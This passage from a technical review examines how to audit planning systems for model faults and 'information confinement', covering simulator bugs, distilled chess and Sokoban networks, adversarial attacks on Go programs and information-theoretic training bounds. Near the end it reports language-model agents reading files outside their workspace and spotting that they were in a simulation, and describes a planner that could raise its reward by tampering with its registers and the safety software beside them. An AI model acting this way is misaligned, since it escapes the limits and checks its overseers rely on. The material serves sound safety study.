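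| Breakdown probability δ | Value of safe gear | Value of risky gear | Difference | Safe horizon for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.17 | 0.83 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

A planner that uses the faulty code picks the fast gear and loses the difference in value. When δ is 0.01, the horizon of 10 is within the safe limit of 11, and the loss is less than 1 point. The paper uses an example with this structure to prove that the formula can't be improved in general.

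The formula is little help with glitches like the one in the warehouse code. The faulty "left" move always leads to a different cell from the one the designers intended, so δ is 1. It would still be 1 if this were the only wrong move among millions, because δ depends on the worst case. A rounding error also makes δ equal to 1 if it changes the last digit of the next state. When δ is 1, the safe horizon is only 1 + ε steps.

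δ also doesn't reliably indicate how much damage a fault will do. In two of the paper's examples, both with a horizon of 10, the largest reversal was 0.66 points for a pair of models with a δ of 0.81, but 4.35 points for a pair with a δ of 0.64. Designers therefore can't assume that nearly correct code is safe, and have to look for its faults.

### Checking invariants

An invariant is a property that should hold throughout every run. In the warehouse, one invariant is that each move changes either the row or the column by exactly 1. The move from cell 5 to cell 4 changes the column by 4 and the row by 1, so checking this rule would stop the search as soon as it generated that move. In a physics simulator, checking that objects don't gain energy from nowhere could have exposed the vibrating robots, though the check has to tolerate small rounding errors.

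Working out how good a plan could be also helps. Feldt did this informally when he distrusted solutions that came too easily. In the warehouse, the goal is four columns from the start, so under the intended rules no plan can have a cost below 4. A plan with a cost of 2 proves that the code is wrong. Engineers have to derive this limit from the intended rules, because a limit calculated by the faulty code would contain the same fault.

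Invariants catch only the violations that someone thought to forbid. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes physicists searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms with a well-tested energy model. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to prevent this, but the next solutions violated a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

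### Writing the model twice

A second team can write the model again from the same specification, without seeing the first team's code. Running "up, left" in the second version would expose the fault. A plan that depends on a glitch must trigger it at some step, so replaying that plan in the second version will reveal the glitch unless both versions share it. The puzzle-playing agent described earlier uses the real game instead of a second version, although the agent can bypass the program that makes the comparison.

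Replaying the plan won't reveal legal moves that the first version wrongly forbids. To find those, the teams have to compare the moves themselves. The full warehouse has only 18 states and four actions, so a program can compare all 72 combinations. Six differ, because the robot can wrap round from either side of the building at three different heights. For a large simulator, the teams can compare only a sample and may miss a rare fault that a planner would find.

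Two versions can also share a fault. If both use the same physics software, both will have its errors. If the specification allows agents to push themselves sideways without requiring contact with the ground, both versions may allow box surfing. An easier test for numerical artifacts is to rerun the plan in the same simulator with much shorter time steps. A real way of walking should still work, while the vibrating robots should lose their free energy. However, small differences can grow over a long simulation, so a mismatch doesn't always indicate an exploit.

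### Testing against a baseline planner

Differential testing gives the same task to two systems and investigates any difference in their results. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that applies this method to agents. When an agent fails a task, AIProbe tries to determine whether the agent is at fault or the task is impossible.

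Engineers list everything that can vary, such as the size of a grid and the positions of obstacles. AIProbe divides each quantity's range into equal intervals and creates tasks by sampling from every interval. A separate search planner then tries sequences of actions in the simulator. If the planner solves a task that the agent fails, AIProbe reports an agent error. If the search shows that no solution exists, AIProbe reports an environment error.

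Mehta and colleagues generated 10,000 tasks at a time in each of five domains. They tested the standard agents and versions with deliberate defects, such as missing information about obstacles or a reward that didn't penalize collisions. The table gives averages over ten runs for four of the domains.

| Domain | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | Errors by standard agent | Errors by agent with both defects |
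|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |
| Three agents moving to landmarks | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 8,998 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 96 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 675 |

The results are clearest in the lava domain, where the standard agent solved every solvable task and failed only on impossible ones. In the aircraft domain, the defective agent made fewer errors than the standard one because its faulty model made it fly faster and so avoid collisions. A low error count is therefore weak evidence that an agent's model is correct. In Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 tasks, so AIProbe couldn't determine whether they were possible.

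In the fifth domain, a walking robot, rounding errors accumulated in the physics software, so the same actions didn't always lead to the same result. The baseline planner couldn't handle this, and the researchers couldn't separate the two kinds of error. This inconsistency would also prevent an auditor from replaying a plan exactly.

A more basic limitation of AIProbe for checking an implemented model is that the agent and the baseline planner use the same simulator. If shelves surrounded the warehouse goal, no route would exist under the intended rules, but with the faulty code the baseline planner would still find "up, left" and classify the task as solvable. An agent that followed the intended rules would fail, and AIProbe would attribute the failure to the agent. To test the simulator, engineers would have to run the baseline planner on a second implementation and look for tasks that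 are solvable in only one of them.

### Checking the input

Sometimes the rules are right but the description of the starting situation is wrong. LeanPlan, the planner whose heuristics come with proofs, exposed an example in Floortile, a domain in which several robots paint floor tiles. A robot may move only onto a tile that the model lists as clear. One training task from the 2023 planning competition listed a tile as clear even though a robot started on it, so a second robot could move onto it. Pereira and colleagues reported the error, and it has since been corrected.

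A plan validator would have accepted a plan with two robots on the same tile, because the task as written allowed it. LeanPlan detected the problem by checking the task against the assumptions of its proof. It also checks that the domain contains exactly the actions the proof covers, which prevents anyone from applying an old proof to changed rules.

A check on the input can protect an entire run if there is also a proof that the actions preserve the property being checked. In Floortile, the invariant is that no tile is both clear and occupied. When a robot moves, its old tile becomes clear and its new tile stops being clear, so the move preserves the invariant. If the invariant also holds at the start, it holds in every state the planner can reach, so there is no need to check each one.

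Input checks catch contradictions, but they miss mistakes that are consistent with everything else, such as the mistyped ramp penalty mentioned earlier. Only someone who knows the real ramp can tell that the number is wrong.

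## Policies distilled from search

Every check so far needs a planner that generates states from a model, so that an auditor can replay them. But searching takes time, and a robot or a chess program may have to answer at once. Developers can use distillation, which means training a network to imitate the decisions of a search and then running the network alone. The result is a policy, a function that takes a state and returns a probability for each action. Distillation is one way to build an amortized planner.

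### From visit counts to weights

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the process for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's design:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, guided by the network's current priors and values.
2. It counts how often the search tried each move from the current position and divides by the total. These shares are the training target.
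3. Training adjusts the weights so that the priors come closer to the target, and so that the value comes closer to the result of the game.
4. The improved network guides the searches in the next games, which supply better targets.

Step 3 minimizes the cross-entropy between the target and the network's priors, −Σ π(a) ln p(a), where π(a) is the share of visits that went to move a and p(a) is the network's prior for it. At the junction in the earlier tree-search example, the search tried "up" 80 times, "right" 20 times and "down" never, so the target is 0.8, 0.2 and 0. With the network's priors of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, the cross-entropy is 0.533. The lowest possible value is 0.500, which the network reaches when its priors equal the target. Training therefore raises the prior for "up" and lowers the other two.

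If "down" was the best move, training has made the mistake worse, because the next search is even less likely to try that move. Leela's training settings counter this by adding random noise to the priors and by treating each untried move in the current position as a certain win until the search has tried it once.

### What an auditor loses

With those settings, a search on a typical chess puzzle makes just over 800 visits. Training keeps one number for each legal move and discards the tree. When the finished network plays alone, it turns the position into move probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions, without building a tree. An auditor can rerun the network and get the same probabilities, but can't check the numbers in between against the rules because they aren't states, costs or moves.

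Software can still remove illegal moves before the network's choice takes effect, as Leela's does, and a validator can still check a finished warehouse route by executing it in the model. But the network's output doesn't show that the route is the best one, or that there was any reason to choose "up" over "right". To find out how the network chose, researchers have to study its internal calculations.

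### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) did this for a Leela network that had learned from the recorded searches of an earlier network. Playing without search, the network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in 15 layers. In each layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares.

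To find positions that call for calculation, the team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Each has one best line of play, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board with a different best move. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how far the probability of the correct first move fell. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the square they had altered, the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

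One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues cut this connection by setting one of the network's about 1.5 million attention weights to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability the network gives the correct move. They also trained a probe to read the third move from the network's activations, and it was right 92% of the time. A similar probe on an untrained network identified the move's landing square 15% of the time.

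This is good evidence that the network calculates ahead in positions that demand it. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does so in every position, and they don't know the exact algorithm.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, where they were faint. Disturbing the squares of one winning line often made the network switch to another, which suggests that it evaluates alternative lines. The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12, the best-understood part of the network, mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much.

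### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Researchers have a better understanding of a smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards. It had no model to search and no search to imitate, so it is an amortized planner but not a distilled one. It has three layers, which it runs three times before each move, and it carries a memory from one move to the next.

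In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the agent's memory to predict, for each square, which way the agent would later push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, these predictions trace routes from boxes to targets. The routes appear before the agent acts, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they become more accurate if the agent has to wait a few steps.

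Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans by altering its memory. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one, and marked the short route as unused and the long one as begun. The long route was taken in 90% to 99% of levels when the routes were for the agent itself, depending on the layer they altered, and in 56% to 81% when the routes were for a box. Random changes of similar size succeeded in at most about a third of levels.

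Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another agent with the same architecture in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The agent's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. In 59 of these, the path channels, a high number on a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Small tables of weights, the plan-extension kernels, lengthen a path one square at a time. A wall produces negative numbers that spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can grow. When two directions compete for the same square, they suppress each other and the stronger one wins.

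Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The description also explains why the agent fails on some larger boards. The agent trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and on much larger boards its plans fade after 10 to 15 squares. It fails on one family of zigzag levels once the board is larger than 15 by 15. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the memory by 1.2, the agent solved these levels up to 25 by 25.

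In another experiment, researchers gave the agent a memory containing two unfinished routes for a box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer one. It normally takes short routes because they connect first, not because it compares lengths. Someone who watched it only on ordinary levels would probably conclude that it minimizes distance.

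### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the Leela network's look-ahead determines its move. They switched off every layer after a given one and recorded the move the network then chose. Its play improved steadily as more layers were kept, from a rating of 351 with none to 2268 with all of them. But in many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the network chose the right move when stopped at an earlier layer and a wrong one when all its layers were used.

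Using the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so the network could follow the winning line after someone else had started it. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate.

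Look-ahead seems to work even in these unsolved puzzles. Patching the landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability of 50% down to 18%. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network rated the position after the correct move above the position after its own choice.

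The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they scored features such as king safety and threats with formulas from an older version of the chess program Stockfish. The early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent. The late layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

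They tested this by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's internal state to push it in a chosen direction. They calculated the direction from ordinary games and chose its strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. When they steered just before the last layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, the network solved 519 of these puzzles that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose it.

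With steering, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering therefore partly makes the network bolder, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices, and the 71.7% figure isn't an exact measure of how many answers caution had suppressed. Other results support the idea of an override more directly. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last round of attention and lost that rank only in the final calculation. When the team steered at layer 2 instead, about three quarters of the gain for the right move still appeared only in the last layer. How the network implements the preference is unknown.

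Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's original training search on every forgotten puzzle, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so the training target was not the problem. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play that move. They probably never did, and a preference that suits most games carried over to positions where following it loses.

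Finding a planning algorithm inside a network therefore does not show that the algorithm determines the output. An auditor could correctly identify the look-ahead, confirm that it affects the move probabilities, and still predict the wrong move in thousands of positions.

### Wrong habits and outside knowledge

A distilled policy can go beyond its supplied model by extrapolating wrongly from its training positions or by using knowledge of the outside world. The forgotten puzzles and the fading Sokoban plans are cases of wrong extrapolation. Leela learned its caution from games against itself, and that caution contains no information about chess players or the computer the program runs on. These networks had little outside knowledge to use, so the experiments can't show how a network with such knowledge would behave.

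In the warehouse example, suppose a firm distils a planner from searches on thousands of grids in which the steep ramp always costs 9. Workers then repair the ramp, and an engineer supplies a grid where it costs 1. The straight route now costs 4, but the network may still take the detour for 10. If the firm had measured the ramp's cost of 9 at its other sites, the detour would carry information about those sites, and information confinement would fail. The detour would reveal nothing about any real building if a random generator had set that cost. The weights could be identical in both cases, so examining the network alone would not distinguish them.

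### How superhuman Go programs lose to a simple trap

Even a great deal of search may not correct a network's wrong extrapolation. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines tree search with a network trained on its own games and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then capturing the ring. The attack works even when KataGo's search makes ten million visits per move. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs.

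In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the training games from positions that contain such rings. For the second, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the new KataGo. Both repairs worked well against attacks used in training, so the team trained new attackers.

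| Repaired network | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions added, December 2023 | Sacrifice of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More positions added, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

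In the second row, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and the newer ring attack to the training positions, but the May network still lost to another version of the ring attack. The separately trained attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the network it beat.

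For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer to see whether the old architecture was causing the blind spot. The new program reached professional strength but still lost to ring attacks. They now suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups of stones that fails for rings. These results cover networks up to May 2024, and later repairs may have done better.

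Search helped much more with Leela's forgotten puzzles. The full engine, which combines the network with search, found the correct first move in 53.7% of them after examining 8 positions, 92.0% after 128 and 99.1% after 2,048. Search probably helped more here because Leela's network usually valued the correct move properly and only its move probabilities were wrong. KataGo seems to misevaluate the ring itself, and a search that uses the same network's values will repeat the error until it searches far enough ahead to reach the capture.

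Developers can test a distilled policy by running the original search on a sample of positions and comparing the two sets of choices. This test would have exposed almost every error on the forgotten puzzles, although a sample from ordinary games would contain few such positions. The test would not expose errors that the policy and the search share. To find those, an auditor needs an exact search of the supplied model or a certificate, and developers usually distil because exact search is too slow.

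### Could a description of the network serve as an audit?

The Sokoban agent is the most favourable case. Its layer sizes imply a little over a million weights. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 75 of its 96 channels and found similar structures in four other agents they trained from different random starting points. But the labels are approximate. A simple formula based on the board and the agent's future moves predicted the box-movement channels with a correlation of 0.66, which accounts for less than half of their variation. Taufeeque and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because the formula can't represent plans the agent considered and rejected.

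They also list behaviour that they can't explain. To save distance, the agent sometimes switches between boxes partway through a plan. Slightly changing an obstacle or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it follows, for no apparent reason. The second behaviour is a serious problem for confinement, because a planner can carry outside information in such choices between plans.

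The Leela network has about 100 million weights, and the description covers only a small part of it. Of its 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified the one in layer 12 and another 78 that follow the moves of knights, bishops and rooks. Blocking the relevant heads from the landing square of the third move had a large effect in 60% of the longer puzzles. But the team selected these puzzles as likely to need look-ahead, so nobody can infer from them what share of the network's ordinary moves the mechanism explains.

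An auditor also needs to know that the described parts of the network are sufficient to produce its behaviour. The experiments show only that each part is necessary for some of that behaviour, because damaging the part changes what the network does. One way to test sufficiency would be to write the described algorithm as a separate program and count how often it chooses the same move as the network, including in positions an opponent has picked to make them disagree.

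Even 99% agreement would not establish information confinement. Choosing among the warehouse's sixteen best routes takes only 4 bits, which just one of the Sokoban agent's 21 unlabelled channels could easily carry. A partial description can disprove confinement by revealing a forbidden influence, but it can't rule out such influences in the part left undescribed. For now, it is most useful for finding weaknesses to test, such as the Sokoban agent's trouble with large boards.

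An auditor of a distilled planner can learn more from the source of its training examples, as in the earlier case of random grids solved with a fixed tie-breaking rule.

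## Limiting what a planner can know: training data, inputs and architecture

It is hard to establish what a trained network contains by inspecting it, and it can be easier to establish what information could have entered it. If nothing that went into training depended on where the supervisor's desk stands, the weights can't depend on it either, however capable the network is. Making this argument requires only a full account of how the developers produced the weights.

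### The data-processing bound

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. If the supervisor is equally likely to be in any of sixteen zones, a camera reading that shows the zone carries 4 bits of information about the supervisor's position. A die roll carries none.

The data-processing inequality says that no amount of processing can add information about the source of some data. In the notation of Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, if people collect data X from a source W and a program turns X into Y, then I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W). For a planner, let W be the world outside the supplied model, D the training data and θ the finished weights. If training uses only D and random numbers unrelated to W, then

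I(θ; W) ≤ I(D; W).

Now suppose that D comes from self-play, meaning that the planner generates its own training data by acting inside the supplied model M. Let R stand for all the random numbers in the run, drawn independently of M and W. A fixed training program g then computes the weights as θ = g(M, R). For somebody who already knows M,

I(θ; W | M) ≤ I(M, R; W | M) = I(R; W | M) = 0.

The first step is the data-processing inequality. The second holds because M adds no information once it is known, and the third because R is independent of everything else.

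A plan depends only on the weights, the model of the task and perhaps some further random numbers, so it adds no information about W either. This establishes the stronger version of information confinement, which compares whole training runs in different worlds. The auditor can establish it without training a second network. The bound covers only information that enters during training. A planner that reads a camera while it works can still violate confinement, so its inputs need a separate check.

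The models used in training also count as supplied, so a number somebody measured for them, like the ramp cost in the distillation example, can influence later plans.

### Self-play from the rules alone

AlphaZero, the game-playing program described earlier, comes close to meeting these conditions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes training it from random weights, without human games. The program played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, then lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program.

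The rules of chess and the training algorithm are short, but the weights take up megabytes, which raises the question of where the knowledge in them came from. Finzi and colleagues answer that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out good chess from the rules at once. A real observer has to do the computation, and the weights store some of the results.

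A network can learn a great deal and still learn only about its supplied model, M, so great skill is not evidence of outside knowledge. Researchers trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off at each step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under one rule they soon learned everything there was to learn, and under another they made no progress. Under a third they kept finding more structure as training went on, although the rule was no longer than the other two.

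A planner's agreement with people is not evidence that it used outside knowledge. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero independently discovered each of the twelve most popular human chess openings and played it frequently during training. A test for knowledge of human openings would wrongly flag AlphaZero, because people and program had both worked from the same rules. The team used the same algorithm for chess, Go and shogi, with almost the same settings, but what each network learned is specific to the rules of its game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

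Planners can learn in a similar way. Without using expert plans, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, start with an uninformed heuristic, use it to search small tasks inside a PDDL model, improve it from the results and search again. After training on stacking tasks with fewer than 30 blocks, their network solved tasks with 488 blocks without any search. It solved all 90 test tasks in three of the ten domains from a 2023 planning competition. AlphaZero's training method did much worse on these tasks, solving none in six of the domains.

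### How outside information gets in

Each assumption behind the zero can fail. The first is that the training program is fixed, but people who know the world choose its settings. Silver and colleagues list all the domain knowledge that AlphaZero received. Most of it restates the rules or the shape of the board, but two settings depend on what games are usually like: the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves, and the length at which they cut off long games. Such figures add nothing if developers compute them from games inside the model, but they carry a little information about people if developers take them from human games.

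Choosing the final network can also add information from outside the model. If developers keep the version that works best in the real building, the same logarithmic limit applies as when they pick one heuristic from 25 candidates. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps, so picking the network from any one of them could add at most 19.4 bits. That is the total for every plan the network will ever produce, whereas the earlier limits for learned heuristics applied to each plan separately. Choosing a network by its results inside the model adds no outside information, as when AlphaZero's predecessor replaced its best network whenever a new one won 55% of the games between them.

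Pretrained parts weaken the bound far more. If training starts from a network already trained on data D₀, the bound becomes I(θ; W | M) ≤ I(D₀; W | M). This bound still holds, but it is useless when D₀ is a large part of the internet. Human game records have the same effect on a smaller scale. DeepChess, an earlier program, learned from a database of expert games, which show how people play and what they tend to overlook. A planner that is supposed to know nothing about people should not learn from such records.

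A simulator can also reveal information about the machine it runs on. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner gave each training search 60 seconds, so information can reach the training data through the timing channel described earlier. AlphaZero avoided this by running exactly 800 simulations per search. But it generated games on 5,000 chips, always with the latest weights, so the relative speed of the chips could affect which weights played which game. A planner seems unlikely to learn anything useful about supervisors this way, but the mutual information is no longer exactly zero.

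Direct access to files is more serious. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), a study of language-model agents running a simulated space habitat, one agent read implementation files outside its workspace. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents by replaying past news, guards against this by running each agent in an isolated process with its own view of the file system. The agent cannot see the simulator's code or the records of other runs, and it can connect only to the servers that run the language model.

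Random numbers are the easiest part to control. Most programs expand a short seed into a long pseudorandom sequence, which carries no more information than the seed. A 32-bit seed can therefore add at most 32 bits of information, even if somebody picked it maliciously.

### What the model itself gives away

The bound limits what a planner knows beyond M, but M may itself contain information about the world. In chess, a game is drawn after fifty moves without progress. A sufficiently general reasoner might ask why anyone would want this rule and conclude that the game has players whose time is limited. The warehouse grid's whole-number penalties and single cell marked 9 also suggest that somebody made it for a purpose.

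The size of the supplied model limits how much information it can give the planner. If each of the warehouse's twenty cells is either a shelf or has a penalty from 1 to 9, the layout takes 20 × log₂ 10 ≈ 66 bits, and the start and goal take about 9 more. In principle, 33 bits can identify one person among eight billion, but only if the planner already has a list of those people. A network trained by self-play has no such list, and its training does not reward speculation. AlphaZero's training measures only how well the network predicts the search's choices and the results of games, and a belief that chess players exist would not improve either prediction.

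Systems with broader knowledge do draw such inferences. The agents in the space habitat worked out that they were in a simulation because equipment readings were all zero at the start, the clocks counted from zero, and the astronauts had placeholder names. One agent identified the simulation software from its sensor names. After the researchers corrected these details, the agents stopped mentioning a simulation in their reports, which doesn't prove that they took the habitat to be real. These agents had learned about simulations before the test began, so the result is weak evidence about a planner trained only inside M. But it does show that a model can contain many clues that its designers haven't noticed.

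*AI in a vat* (2025) argues that designers could in principle build a compressed world that no agent, however intelligent, could distinguish from a full simulation. Such a world must reproduce everything the agent would observe in the full simulation, including any people it would meet. It is therefore suitable for testing an agent's behaviour, but not for building a model that leaves people out.

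A planner can learn much more from a model built from real observations than from a hand-written one. Holtman considers an agent that builds its planning world from its own sensor readings. His standard for accurate learning does not exclude the agent's own computer from that world, and the agent might also learn about the computer by reading its design documents online. Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the total to the computer's input registers, and the reward is whatever number is in those registers. If the planning world includes the sensor and the registers, the planner can raise its reward by making paperclips or by altering either the sensor or the registers. Altering the registers might also break the safety software on the same machine.

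All three options lie inside M, so this planner is confined to M and still dangerous. Holtman's remedies change its incentives instead of its knowledge. He would cap the reward, surround the computer with intrusion sensors, and penalize triggering them by, say, 200 times the most that tampering could gain. A plan with a 99% chance of escaping detection then has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 times that gain. This works only if the learned model represents the sensors accurately. A short, handwritten model avoids the problem because anyone can check that it contains no computer.

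### Networks that cannot read names

A hand-written model can still leak information through its labels, such as the cell called "gap_where_workers_stand" in an earlier example. Designers can prevent this by choosing a network that cannot read them. Many recent planners use graph neural networks, which receive a task as a list of facts, such as "cell x is next to cell y". Every object starts with the same numbers, usually zeros, whatever its label. In each round, every fact sends a message to the objects it mentions, and each object combines its messages and updates its numbers. After the last round, another function uses the numbers to score the possible actions.

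Two example tasks each have four cells in a row and differ only in the names they use. The robot is in the second cell and has to reach the fourth. In this toy network, each cell has one number. In every round, the network adds to each cell's number the previous numbers of its neighbours, plus 1 if the robot is in that cell and 10 if that cell is the goal.

| Name in task 1 | Name in task 2 | Role | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
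|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | forklift_charger | empty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c2 | staff_door | robot | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c3 | gap_where_workers_stand | empty | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| c4 | packing_station | goal | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The robot moves to the neighbour with the higher number, which is the third cell in both tasks. The arithmetic doesn't use the names. Real networks use longer lists of numbers and learned functions, but the same reasoning applies. Matching objects start with the same numbers. If their numbers are the same before a round, they receive the same messages and still have the same numbers after it, so the final scores must match.

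*Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that general policies treat two states alike if renaming the objects turns one into the other. In Gripper, where a robot carries n balls between two rooms, this reduces more than 2ⁿ states to 6n distinct situations.

Object names can still affect a choice between two cells with exactly the same role, because the cells get the same score and software may then pick the alphabetically first name. A random choice avoids this. Most of these networks also learn a separate function for each relation, such as "next to", so they ignore object names but still depend on which relation is which. *GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) removes this dependence as well. It describes each relation by the actions that require it, make it true or make it false. A test that runs after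 every change to the input format renames everything in a task and confirms that the network's input stays identical.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are not guaranteed to treat renamed tasks alike. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) trains them to do so, but the trained behavior can fail on new inputs, so it needs testing.

Ignoring names also doesn't prevent a planner from learning outside knowledge from its training data. A graph network trained on the human drivers' logs would still steer around the supervisor's desk. Information confinement therefore requires both the right architecture and training data free of such knowledge.

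### How well they plan, and what they cannot tell apart

Networks that ignore object names now compete with the best conventional planners. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) combines such a network with a short search of the supplied model before each decision. The combined system solved 668 of the 900 tasks from the 2023 competition, while LAMA, a strong conventional planner, solved 586. It solved every task in three domains, but only 13 of 90 in Sokoban and none in Floortile.

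The planner gives no proof that its plans are optimal. In some domains no general policy can be optimal, according to *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025). The earlier remedy of accepting only one provably optimal plan is therefore often unavailable, so it matters more where the weights came from.

GADAR is more strictly limited in what it can know, and its performance suffers more as a result. A single network trained on seven domains solved 58.3% of test tasks in those domains. It solved 22.6% in domains it had not trained on, compared with 3.3% for random legal moves.

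Basic graph networks are also known to treat some different states as identical. Suppose two robots each have to reach their own station. In one state both have arrived, and in another each is at the other's station. In both states, every robot is at one station and has one station as its goal, and every station holds one robot and is the goal of one. The network therefore passes the same messages in both states and can't tell the finished task from the unfinished one. Drexler and colleagues found this problem in a domain about cars on a ferry, and solved it by marking in the input which goals are already met.

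They searched 18 domains for pairs of states that such networks confuse and found none in 11. Even with the goals marked, four domains (Barman, Grid, Logistics and Satellite) had confusable states at different distances from the goal. A more powerful method that compares pairs of objects distinguished all the states, but networks with that power need more data and are harder to train. The short search used by Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues often makes this power unnecessary because it handles the steps where the network would have to make such distinctions. Their system solved 88 of 90 Satellite tasks and, in a separate test, every Grid and Logistics task.

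GADAR also performs poorly on Logistics, a domain where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. It solved only 2.7% of these tasks even after training on them, possibly because loading a truck and loading an aeroplane have the same structure and the network cannot tell them apart. A version that gave each action and relation its own slot solved 18.6%, but it solved no tasks in unseen domains. The slots are arbitrary and carry no English meaning, so designers can recover some performance without giving the planner any knowledge of what a truck is.

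### Records for an auditor

The bound is only as reliable as the account of the training run. To apply it, an auditor would need:

- the training code, its settings and the exact software versions;
- the training tasks or the program that generated them, and the origin of any measured number they contain;
- the seed, and evidence of how the developers chose it;
- a log of every run, including discarded ones, and the reason for keeping the final network.

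The last item matters because developers who try a thousand seeds and report one can add up to 10 bits of information through that choice. They can rule this out by publishing the code before drawing the seed in public.

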